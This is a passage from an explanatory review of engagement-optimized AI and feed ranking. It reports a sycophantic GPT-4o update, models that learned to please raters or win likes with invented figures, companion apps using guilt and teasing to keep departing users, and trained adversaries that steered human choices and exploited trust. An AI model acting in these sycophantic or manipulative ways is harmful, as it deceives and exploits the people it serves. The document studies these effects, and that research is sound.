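All the users were simulated. The researchers designed them to reward bad advice, and they concede that the setting with later ratings is unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and target people who would reward such behavior, if those people exist and their messages identify them, but they can't show how many such people there are. Part of the result is supported by a study with real people, which Williams and colleagues cite. In that study, by Wen and colleagues, models trained on human ratings learned to convince evaluators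 that wrong answers were right.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

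OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. It had also made changes involving more recent data and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

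Before OpenAI launched the update, a small group of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. Facebook had faced a similar choice when its demotion of posts that were "bad for the world" reduced visits. Both companies chose the metric over a judgment that was harder to measure, although OpenAI reversed its decision within days and said it would block future launches over such concerns.

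The episode shows that a company can regret an update that real users liked in a short test. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same model trained with and without them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports experiments in which volunteers talked to sycophantic or neutral versions of GPT-4o. As the title indicates, the sycophantic version changed how people felt about dealing with other people, which matters if such chatbots appeal to the need to belong. However, the researchers designed the flattery by hand, using written instructions, so the studies don't test what training on approval would have produced.

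### Models that compete for an audience

A chatbot is usually rewarded for pleasing one person at a time. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience, as human creators try to do. In the social media task, a model wrote two posts about the same news article, with instructions to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. Twenty simulated users then commented on the posts, and each chose one to like. Training made the model more likely to write posts similar to the winning one and, in one version of the method, also taught it to predict the users' comments.

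El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured disinformation by counting posts that contained a number not in the article. In their best-known result, Qwen gained 7.5% in engagement while disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The 7.5% gain means that Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

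The table shows the results for the version trained on comments. El and Zou ran everything twice, once with simulated users described by short biographies and once with simulated users described by age, sex, education, income and type of area.

| Model | Simulated users described by | Contests won against untrained model | Posts with invented numbers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biography | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
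| Llama | Biography | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Qwen | Demographics | 55.7% | 2.70% → 4.79% |
| Llama | Demographics | 55.8% | 5.86% → 5.66% |

Disinformation rose clearly for Qwen but not for Llama, which gained engagement while producing fewer made-up numbers. Populist language in campaign statements rose more consistently, increasing for both models with both audiences.

Invented numbers can't explain most of Qwen's success either. They appeared in about 3% more of its posts, so even if each one had turned a loss into a win, they would account for only 3 of the 7.5 percentage points. The rest must have come from something the measure misses, such as a livelier style or false claims without numbers. The measure also treats all invented numbers alike, including those unlikely to have attracted many likes. In one example, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of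 78.

The simulated audience may also differ from a real one. One of the sample biographies belongs to Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and a language model playing her may not like the same posts as a person would. El and Zou checked this only for sales pitches and only with Llama. Thirty-eight people made 925 choices between product descriptions and preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in simulation. El and Zou treated the choices as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result because each person made about 24 of them.

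Even so, this is decent evidence that a model can learn from simulated customers how to appeal to real ones, though it doesn't show that deception worked on them. The share of that model's pitches containing misrepresentation had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%, less than the baseline varied between runs, and nobody tested whether people preferred the misleading pitches. El and Zou also acknowledge that real readers might notice a false claim and punish it.

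### Companion apps

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character, and make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. Their makers therefore have a reason to prolong conversations, and Chai's research shows that at least one maker trained a model to do so.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited how six popular companion apps, including Chai, Replika and Character.AI, respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that it had more to tell them.

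De Freitas and colleagues then tested these tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. The tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app. People who say goodbye have indicated that they want to end the conversation, so this study comes closer to showing exploitation than most evidence about feeds, which record how long people stay but not when they meant to leave.

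The study does not show where the tactics came from. A company could have written them into a companion's instructions, or the model could have learned them from fiction, where characters often beg each other to stay. Training that rewards longer conversations would tend to reinforce them either way.

Engagement has not guaranteed a profit. Character.AI, where users create and talk to their own characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Dupré (2026) reports in Futurism that it had about 21 million user accounts, at least 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, but did not earn enough to cover the cost of running the service. It had also settled several lawsuits over harm to young users, including one by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said the platform would stay open while it looked for a buyer. By early December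 it had chosen a buyer, and the sale was awaiting a court hearing. The price included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

### Feeds of generated video

Cost has also held back feeds of AI-generated video. OpenAI opened one in September 2025 with the Sora app, announced in *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025). Users typed a description, the model made a short clip, and others could scroll through the results. OpenAI said at the time that it was not optimizing the feed for time spent and wanted people to create more than they consumed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself got "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026).

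Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store, but Wallstreetcn's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了* reports that downloads then kept falling while the app used huge amounts of computing power every day. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app, and closed it on April 26. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes plans to bring it back.

Meta launched a similar feed, Vibes, in the fall of 2025. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) asked whether TikTok's format could work when nearly everyone involved is a bot. Meta has kept adding generative products, including Pocket, an app for making small interactive "gizmos" from text prompts (Hutchinson, *Meta launches Pocket creative app*, July 2026). Generated posts also compete with everything else on Instagram and Facebook. On December 2, 2026, Meta said that unlabeled realistic AI-generated images,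 video and audio could become ineligible for recommendation, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content*.

In these feeds, a person still thinks of each video and a ranking system decides who sees it, so the feeds speed up human creators' work more than they replace it. A fully automated system would generate videos without anyone typing a prompt and train the video model on how long people watched. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has described doing this. Generating several clips for each viewer and showing only the best one would also multiply the computing costs that closed Sora, while creators supply an ordinary feed with videos for almost nothing.

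## What engagement ranking selects, compared with what users say they want

Ranking posts by engagement serves users well only if users engage with what they want to see. This holds whether people or models make the posts. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behavior, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Since 2023, several studies have compared the two on real feeds, mostly using political posts.

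### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips and wants more, or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user looks at one item after another, and four quantities determine how the session goes:

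- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which makes the user go on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

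The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. It then wants to leave, but the user keeps going until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time and gives the reflective self nothing in return. So:

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

user's valuation = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

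The reflective self can foresee this. If the valuation would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5, and the reflective self starts out wanting ten items (q = 0.9). The table shows what happens if the platform makes the content either more moreish or interesting for longer.

| Content | Items viewed | User's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
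| More moreish (p = 0.5) | 11 | 4 |
| Much more moreish (p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more again (p = 0.84) | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer (p = 0, q = 0.929) | 14 | 7 |

A platform that measures only time spent can't distinguish the two kinds of content that keep users viewing for 14 items. The two would score the same in an A/B test, although users value a visit at 1 with one kind and 7 with the other.

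If the platform keeps raising p, sessions grow to 15 items, where a visit is worth nothing to the user. Raising p any further makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit. This could explain why some heavy users of an app suddenly delete their accounts.

Moreish content isn't always bad for the user. Suppose content with more impulsive appeal is also somewhat more valuable, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user's valuation then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. After that it falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions last nearly 19 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to what the user wants only while the valuation is rising.

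The platform in the model tries to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's judgment is the user's real preference, and give no weight to the impulsive self's pleasure. If each of the four unwanted items at p = 0.8 gave pleasure worth the time it took, the user would be as well off as with the original content.

### What Twitter's ranking added

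For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

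The comparison with followed accounts matters because an angry feed might only mean that someone follows angry people. But users might also want the angriest posts from those accounts and have no way to ask for them. Asking users about individual tweets tests this possibility.

The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD is a medium one.

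| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility toward an opposing political group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

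The ranking promoted angry political tweets that people wanted less than the newest ones from accounts they followed. This is decent evidence that engagement and stated preference diverge for political posts, though the difference in preference was small. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ranked feed. The non-political tweets it showed probably made up for the political ones, although a different mix of topics could also have raised the average.

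The ranked feed made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. Milli and colleagues had expected it to reduce the negative emotions, because companies test whether rankings bring users back, and happier users seemed more likely to return. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is different from scrolling past them.

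### Users' values and their replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) judged X's feed against users' general values. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked them how they prioritized 19 basic values, such as tradition, achievement and caring, from a widely used psychological scheme. A language model identified the values expressed in posts by the accounts each person followed. The researchers then estimated which values made X more likely to put a post in the For You feed.

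They compared these results with each person's priorities using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.30 for the values in posts from followed accounts, but −0.15 for the values X amplified. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their priorities, but X's selection from those accounts slightly favored values they ranked lower.

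The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. This is good evidence of a mismatch for Democrats but not for Republicans. The difference between the parties may partly depend on which values X promoted at the time. It amplified posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

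Epstein and colleagues think that replies explain much of the mismatch. People's own values matched the values in posts they liked or reposted fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. This fits Bier's account, in which X gave heavy weight to predicted replies and so showed more ragebait to people who replied in anger.

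The evidence on replies is limited, however. The researchers had 961 engagement events with value labels, from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which suggests only about 65 replies. The study was also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the paper by stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper, users were more likely to like and repost content they agreed with, and likes and reposts were much more common than replies.

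A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence that a user doesn't want a post than the user's own rejection of it. Someone who ranks tradition low among their values might still enjoy a post about a village festival. Participants thought X amplified values slightly in line with their own, so either they hadn't noticed the mismatch or it didn't bother them much.

### Bluesky with three different feeds

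Bluesky is a social network that lets outsiders build their own ranking algorithms, so researchers don't need a company's permission to test one. William Brady, whose earlier work examined how likes teach people to express outrage, led an experiment there with 2,000 American users. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

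- An engagement feed promoted the posts that users were most likely to respond to.
- A chronological feed showed the newest posts first.
- A "diversified" feed demoted toxic posts and people who posted extremely often, and promoted constructive discussion.

The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from the other groups'. After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

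According to the peer review file for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), referees raised two relevant objections to the original study plan. One referee thought that measuring what each feed showed was mostly a check that the researchers' own algorithms worked. That is fair for the diversified feed, which they designed to reduce toxicity. It is a weaker objection to the engagement feed, because they designed that feed to maximize engagement and the outrage was a by-product. The result may not apply to X or Instagram, which use different ranking models.

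Another referee warned that the planned sample of 1,600 could reliably detect effects on attitudes only if they were about 0.10 standard deviations or larger, and that effects in this field are usually much smaller. The final sample was only somewhat larger than planned, so the experiment provides better evidence about what people saw than about whether it changed their attitudes.

### Turning the ranking on and off

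In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's ranking on 4,965 American users. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned participants to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the ranking on and of turning it off.

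| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 SD | +0.01 SD |

In the table, only the first three figures for turning the ranking on are statistically significant. People who switched to the ranked feed also began following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this explains why turning the ranking off did so little. People who had used the ranked feed for years had already followed accounts it introduced, and posts from those accounts kept appearing in the chronological feed.

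That explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to political posts. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups could differ in other ways. The estimated effects of turning the ranking on are also based on only about 1,200 people.

Milli et al. and Epstein et al. both used the accounts people follow as a baseline. If ranking influences whom people follow, that baseline is an imperfect record of what they wanted, and the comparisons could understate how much ranking changes a feed over several years.

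Many of the differences between the feeds had little to do with hostility. Entertainment accounts supplied 42% of the posts in the chronological feed and 52% in the ranked one, while the share from news organizations fell from 27% to 11%. The share of political posts rose only from 47% to 50%. Ranked posts averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 for chronological posts.

The lack of an effect on life satisfaction is some evidence that ranking doesn't make users much worse off. But one feed may be too small a part of a person's life to change their overall satisfaction, even if they regret much of the time they spend on it.

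During the 2020 US election, academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram users with Meta's cooperation. GW Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that replacing the ranked feeds with chronological ones substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. The chronological feeds also showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that this and other changes to the feeds did not sway participants' political attitudes.

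The chronological feed experiment at Meta only turned ranking off, and turning it off didn't change attitudes on X either, so the experiment doesn't show that years of ranking had no effect on users' opinions. Posts can change people's opinions whether or not they enjoy them, and a feed can also show people posts they don't want without changing their opinions. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding that Twitter users disliked some of what the ranking selected.

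### Ranking by stated preferences and values

A chronological feed is a convenient comparison, but it orders tweets by time, not by what people want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on what people want by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. The simulated feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's.

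The feed ranked by what users said they wanted was also more one-sided. It had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side were still about as common. People may therefore endorse the bias toward their own side on reflection, and it may not be just an impulse that the ranking exploits. However, the pool of tweets was small, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of it. People might have wanted civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them.

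People could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke the ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. A platform could therefore respect stated preferences and still have some choice among posts that users want equally.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people rank their own X feeds by the values they cared about. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell the resulting feed from X's own in a blind comparison, though this became harder when they combined several values. Across 188 feeds, the new order had a correlation of only 0.06 with X's, which means the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

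The near-zero correlation means that a post's position in X's feed is almost unrelated to how well it fits the values people chose. It does not mean that X favors the opposite values, or that people would be happier with the new feed. Epstein, who also worked on this project, told 404 Media that ranking by values could create echo chambers in which people see only content that agrees with their own values, "a very scary and dark reality."

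Other researchers have ranked feeds by what they thought would be good for society. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the position of posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. This shifted users' feelings toward the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

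Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Participants got the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added news from credible outlets.

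On average, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 points out of 100. They had no detectable effect on well-being. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's own ranking was not the best possible for time spent. A less divisive feed therefore doesn't always reduce engagement, at least on desktop computers, the only devices the extension could run on.

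Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms overall with the alternative feeds, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the feed with added news and another that showed posts defying political stereotypes. The feed that demoted toxic posts reduced hostility between parties without significantly worsening users' experience. A feed can become better for society while moving further from what users want, or the reverse.

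### Objections to relying on what people say

Economists have usually trusted what people do over what they say, partly because people don't have to act on their survey answers and may give ones that make them look good. Milli and colleagues' participants did not seem to be doing this, since the feed built from their answers kept the attacks on their opponents. The problem may be worse for questions about values, because few people would admit to caring more about dominance than about other people. But Epstein and colleagues found that people's reported values matched the accounts they followed, so the answers were not just attempts to look good.

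Platforms have also found stated preferences useful. Many predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in their rankings. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that this can improve retention. It probably wouldn't help if people gave those answers only to flatter themselves.

A harder objection is that people may enjoy things they wouldn't endorse. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tested this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to, and trained models to predict both answers. In the main experiment, they gave 6,488 new participants an article chosen by one of the models or at random.

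Among the 2,504 people for whom the two models' predictions differed, 52% chose to read the article they were predicted to actually want, compared with 40% for the one they were predicted to ideally want. They also enjoyed the "actual" articles more (4.02 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.52 for the "ideal" ones). But people who read an ideal article felt better off afterward (3.91 compared with 3.20), felt their time was better spent (4.26 compared with 3.87), and were slightly more inclined to use the service again.

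These results support the distinction between an impulsive and a reflective self, but they don't show which self a feed should serve. Someone who reads celebrity gossip after work may be getting the break they wanted. The word "ideally" also encourages people to pick articles that seem good for them, which may do well on a question about feeling better off. The case against the feed is stronger when people neither enjoy a post nor approve of it afterward, but Khambatta and colleagues found that the articles people were drawn to were more enjoyable.

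People used Meta's platforms less when it switched them to chronological feeds, but that drop doesn't show how much they valued the ranking. Some of the extra time on a ranked feed probably reflects better posts, since Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. However, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people also spend more time when the content is harder to leave, even if it is no better.

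### Evidence outside politics

The clearest evidence of a gap between what ranking selects and what users say they want concerns political posts on Twitter. Political posts made up about half of the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, so the gap matters a good deal there. Because there is less to be angry about in cooking videos or friends' holiday photos, the gap may matter much less in feeds of those.

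Khambatta and colleagues' articles covered many subjects. Their model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while their model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. The gap between what people click and what they would choose on reflection therefore extends beyond politics. But each person received a single article as part of a survey, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gap is in an ordinary feed.

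*Compass* (2026) describes a video system that lets people say what they want to see more of and what to avoid. About 49% of the videos its users watched matched something they had asked for, compared with 20% in a comparison group. Its users also spent a larger share of their viewing time on such videos, which suggests that people will watch what they say they want if a feed offers it. The difference in unwanted videos, 6.5% compared with 19%, could have been due to chance. The comparison system also filtered out videos that people wanted to avoid, so the study doesn't measure how far a feed ranked only by engagement would depart from their wishes.

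## Experiments in which a machine searches for weaknesses in human choice

Researchers who study real feeds have to ask people what they want, and the answers are open to dispute. In a laboratory game, researchers decide what counts as winning, pay players for it and give the machine a different goal. They can then check whether the machine reached its goal by reducing what the players earned.

### An adversary trained on a model of people

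Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built machines of this kind, which they call adversaries, for three simple games. The method has three steps:

1. People play the game normally, and a small neural network learns to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. This network then serves as a stand-in for a person.
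2. A second network, the adversary, plays against the stand-in over and over. It controls part of the game, such as when rewards appear, and reinforcement learning strengthens the moves that push the stand-in toward a target.
3. The finished adversary plays against new people.

Training the adversary directly on people would have taken too long, because it needs a huge number of games and people respond slowly. In two of the three games, the last step also uses the stand-in. It tracks the real player's choices, and the adversary uses the stand-in's internal state as a summary of what that player has learned so far.

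The experiment is a small, controlled case of learned search because the researchers chose the target and the rules but gave the adversary no information about why people choose as they do.

### Two options with equal rewards

In the first game, a bandit task, people chose between two squares 100 times. A smiley or sad face showed whether they had won a cent or nothing. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares carried a reward. It tried to make people choose one particular square, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each.

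The stand-in learned from the choices of 484 people. The adversary then played against 157 new people, who chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. This was lower than the 76.4% the adversary achieved against the stand-in, perhaps because the new players differed from those in the training data.

The adversary could favor one square because players saw only the result of the square they chose. A reward on the unchosen square counted toward that square's 25, but the player never learned of it. The adversary therefore put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one.

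In an invented example with 100 trials, a player chooses the target 90% of the time in the first half and 60% of the time in the second. Each square carries 25 rewards, and the adversary places all 50 in the first half. The player finds about 22.5 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other square's. Since the player chooses the target 75 times and the other square 25 times over the whole game, 30% of target choices are rewarded, compared with 10% of choices of the other square. This difference arises because the adversary places the rewards when the player favors the target most. If the player chose the target 75% of the time throughout, 25% of choices would be rewarded for both squares.

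In simulated games, the adversary created opportunities to hide rewards from the player. In one game, it rewarded the target continuously until the player settled on it, then used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing that square. It also reduced the target's rewards to an occasional one, which saved some for later, and briefly increased them whenever the player strayed. In another game, the simulated player tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary put a reward on the other square just after the player left it.

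Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. This adversary used a different strategy and got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time. In the first half, it gave a few rewards to the target and none to the other square. Near the end, it gave out the other square's rewards, along with enough target rewards to cancel their effect.

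The strategies did not transfer well. In simulation, the adversary trained on Q-learners, a textbook model of learning, got the human stand-in to choose the target only 58.1% of the time, losing about two thirds of its advantage over chance. The adversary trained on human data got Q-learners to choose the target 55.2% of the time. Each adversary probably depended on its opponent's habits. A Q-learner doesn't revise its estimate of an option it isn't choosing, so a few early rewards can keep it on the target for a long time. People may switch for other reasons, such as a tendency to alternate.

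### Provoking errors and building trust

The second game tested self-control. On each of 350 trials, players saw a shape and had to press the space bar unless it was a rare shape, which appeared on 10% of trials. The adversary chose only which trials showed the rare shape, and it received no information about the individual player.

The 139 people who played against the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people were more likely to slip, but spread them out enough that players couldn't avoid errors by concentrating for only a short stretch. The analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so it doesn't show how the schedule affects the least attentive players.

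The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units, each worth a cent, and could invest any number. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which chose how much to give back. One version of the adversary learned to maximize its own earnings. At first it returned up to 75% even when the investment was small, then it cut repayments sharply once people were investing more, and it repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 human partners than a program that repaid at random.

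Confidence tricksters already know this strategy. The adversary, which had no concept of trust, rediscovered it from records of how people respond to random repayments.

Dezfouli and colleagues then used the same method to train a second adversary to make both players' total earnings as equal as possible. If a person invested 10 units, for example, the adversary received 30 and gave back about a third, which left both players with 20. Across its 155 partners, the gap between the two players' earnings was smaller than with random repayments or the selfish adversary.

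The fair adversary also began with generous repayments to build trust, because it couldn't equalize earnings if people invested too little. Someone who invests fewer than 5 units keeps more than 15, while the adversary receives less than 15 even if it repays nothing. It still steered people toward a goal they hadn't chosen, though many of them would probably accept it.

An algorithm can also work toward the person's own goal. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) describes games in which online volunteers tried to keep a circle as small as possible while a learning algorithm controlled the other half of the game. The experimenters had set that goal, but a feed would first have to infer what its users want, which is harder.

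### The choice engineering competition

The bandit task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to compare two ways of influencing people. "Choice architects" rely on psychological principles and intuition. "Choice engineers" use a quantitative model of how people choose and have a computer search for the best schedule of rewards. Entrants could submit a fixed schedule or a program that responded to the player's choices.

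About 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules put 25 rewards on each option, far too many to test on people. A model of how people choose makes it possible to search among them, but the search helps only if the model is right. Dan and Loewenstein showed this with a simulated Q-learner. An intuitive schedule, with all the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end, led it to choose the target 55% of the time. A fixed schedule optimized for Q-learning raised this to 64%, and a program that also responded to the learner's choices raised it to 70%. A schedule and a program optimized for a different model of choice reached only 53% and 52%, worse than the intuitive schedule.

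The organizers then tested the entries on 3,521 people, assigning more of them to the schedules that were doing well. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the most effective schedule came from CATIE, a model by the psychologists Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev. The model combines several tendencies, including inertia and sensitivity to trends. Its schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

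That account seems to cover only the fixed schedules, because another entry, RaCaS, did better. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes RaCaS, a program that responded to players. Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem had based it on a psychological hunch. Players chose its target 69.8% of the time. Its two versions beat the best fixed schedule by 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 percentage points (95% confidence intervals), which puts that schedule at about 65%.

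The margin between the best fixed schedules was much smaller. *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account, reports that their intuitive fixed schedule reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner's result. CATIE may have clearly beaten the intuitive schedules as a group without clearly beating the best one.

| Method | Responds to the player | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed schedule, apparently from CATIE | No | about 65% |
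| RaCaS team's intuitive fixed schedule | No | about 64% |
| RaCaS, based on intuition | Yes | 69.8% |
| Trained adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues | Yes | 70% |

The CATIE schedule, based on a quantitative model, narrowly beat the other fixed schedules, but RaCaS, based on intuition, won overall. That comparison is not fair, because RaCaS could respond to players and the CATIE schedule could not. In the simulations, responding to players added six points by itself. The trained adversary is a better match for RaCaS, and its learned strategy did about as well on this task as the human-designed one, although the adversary was not in the competition and played different people.

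The categories also overlap. Psychologists built the CATIE model, so its success is partly a success for theory. The designers of RaCaS also used trial and error. They tried early schedules on colleagues, who repeatedly said they had worked out the logic. This suggested that people like to feel they understand a pattern, and the team refined the program through further lab tests.

RaCaS at first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. Trying the other option suspended the pattern. The program placed the other option's rewards when the player was also due a reward on the target, or left them until the end. Its designers devised much the same way of hiding rewards as the trained adversary did.

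Players were trying to win as many rewards as possible, but under RaCaS they averaged about 25, no more than they would have won by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 and the rest won 24.6, a difference worth only about three cents.

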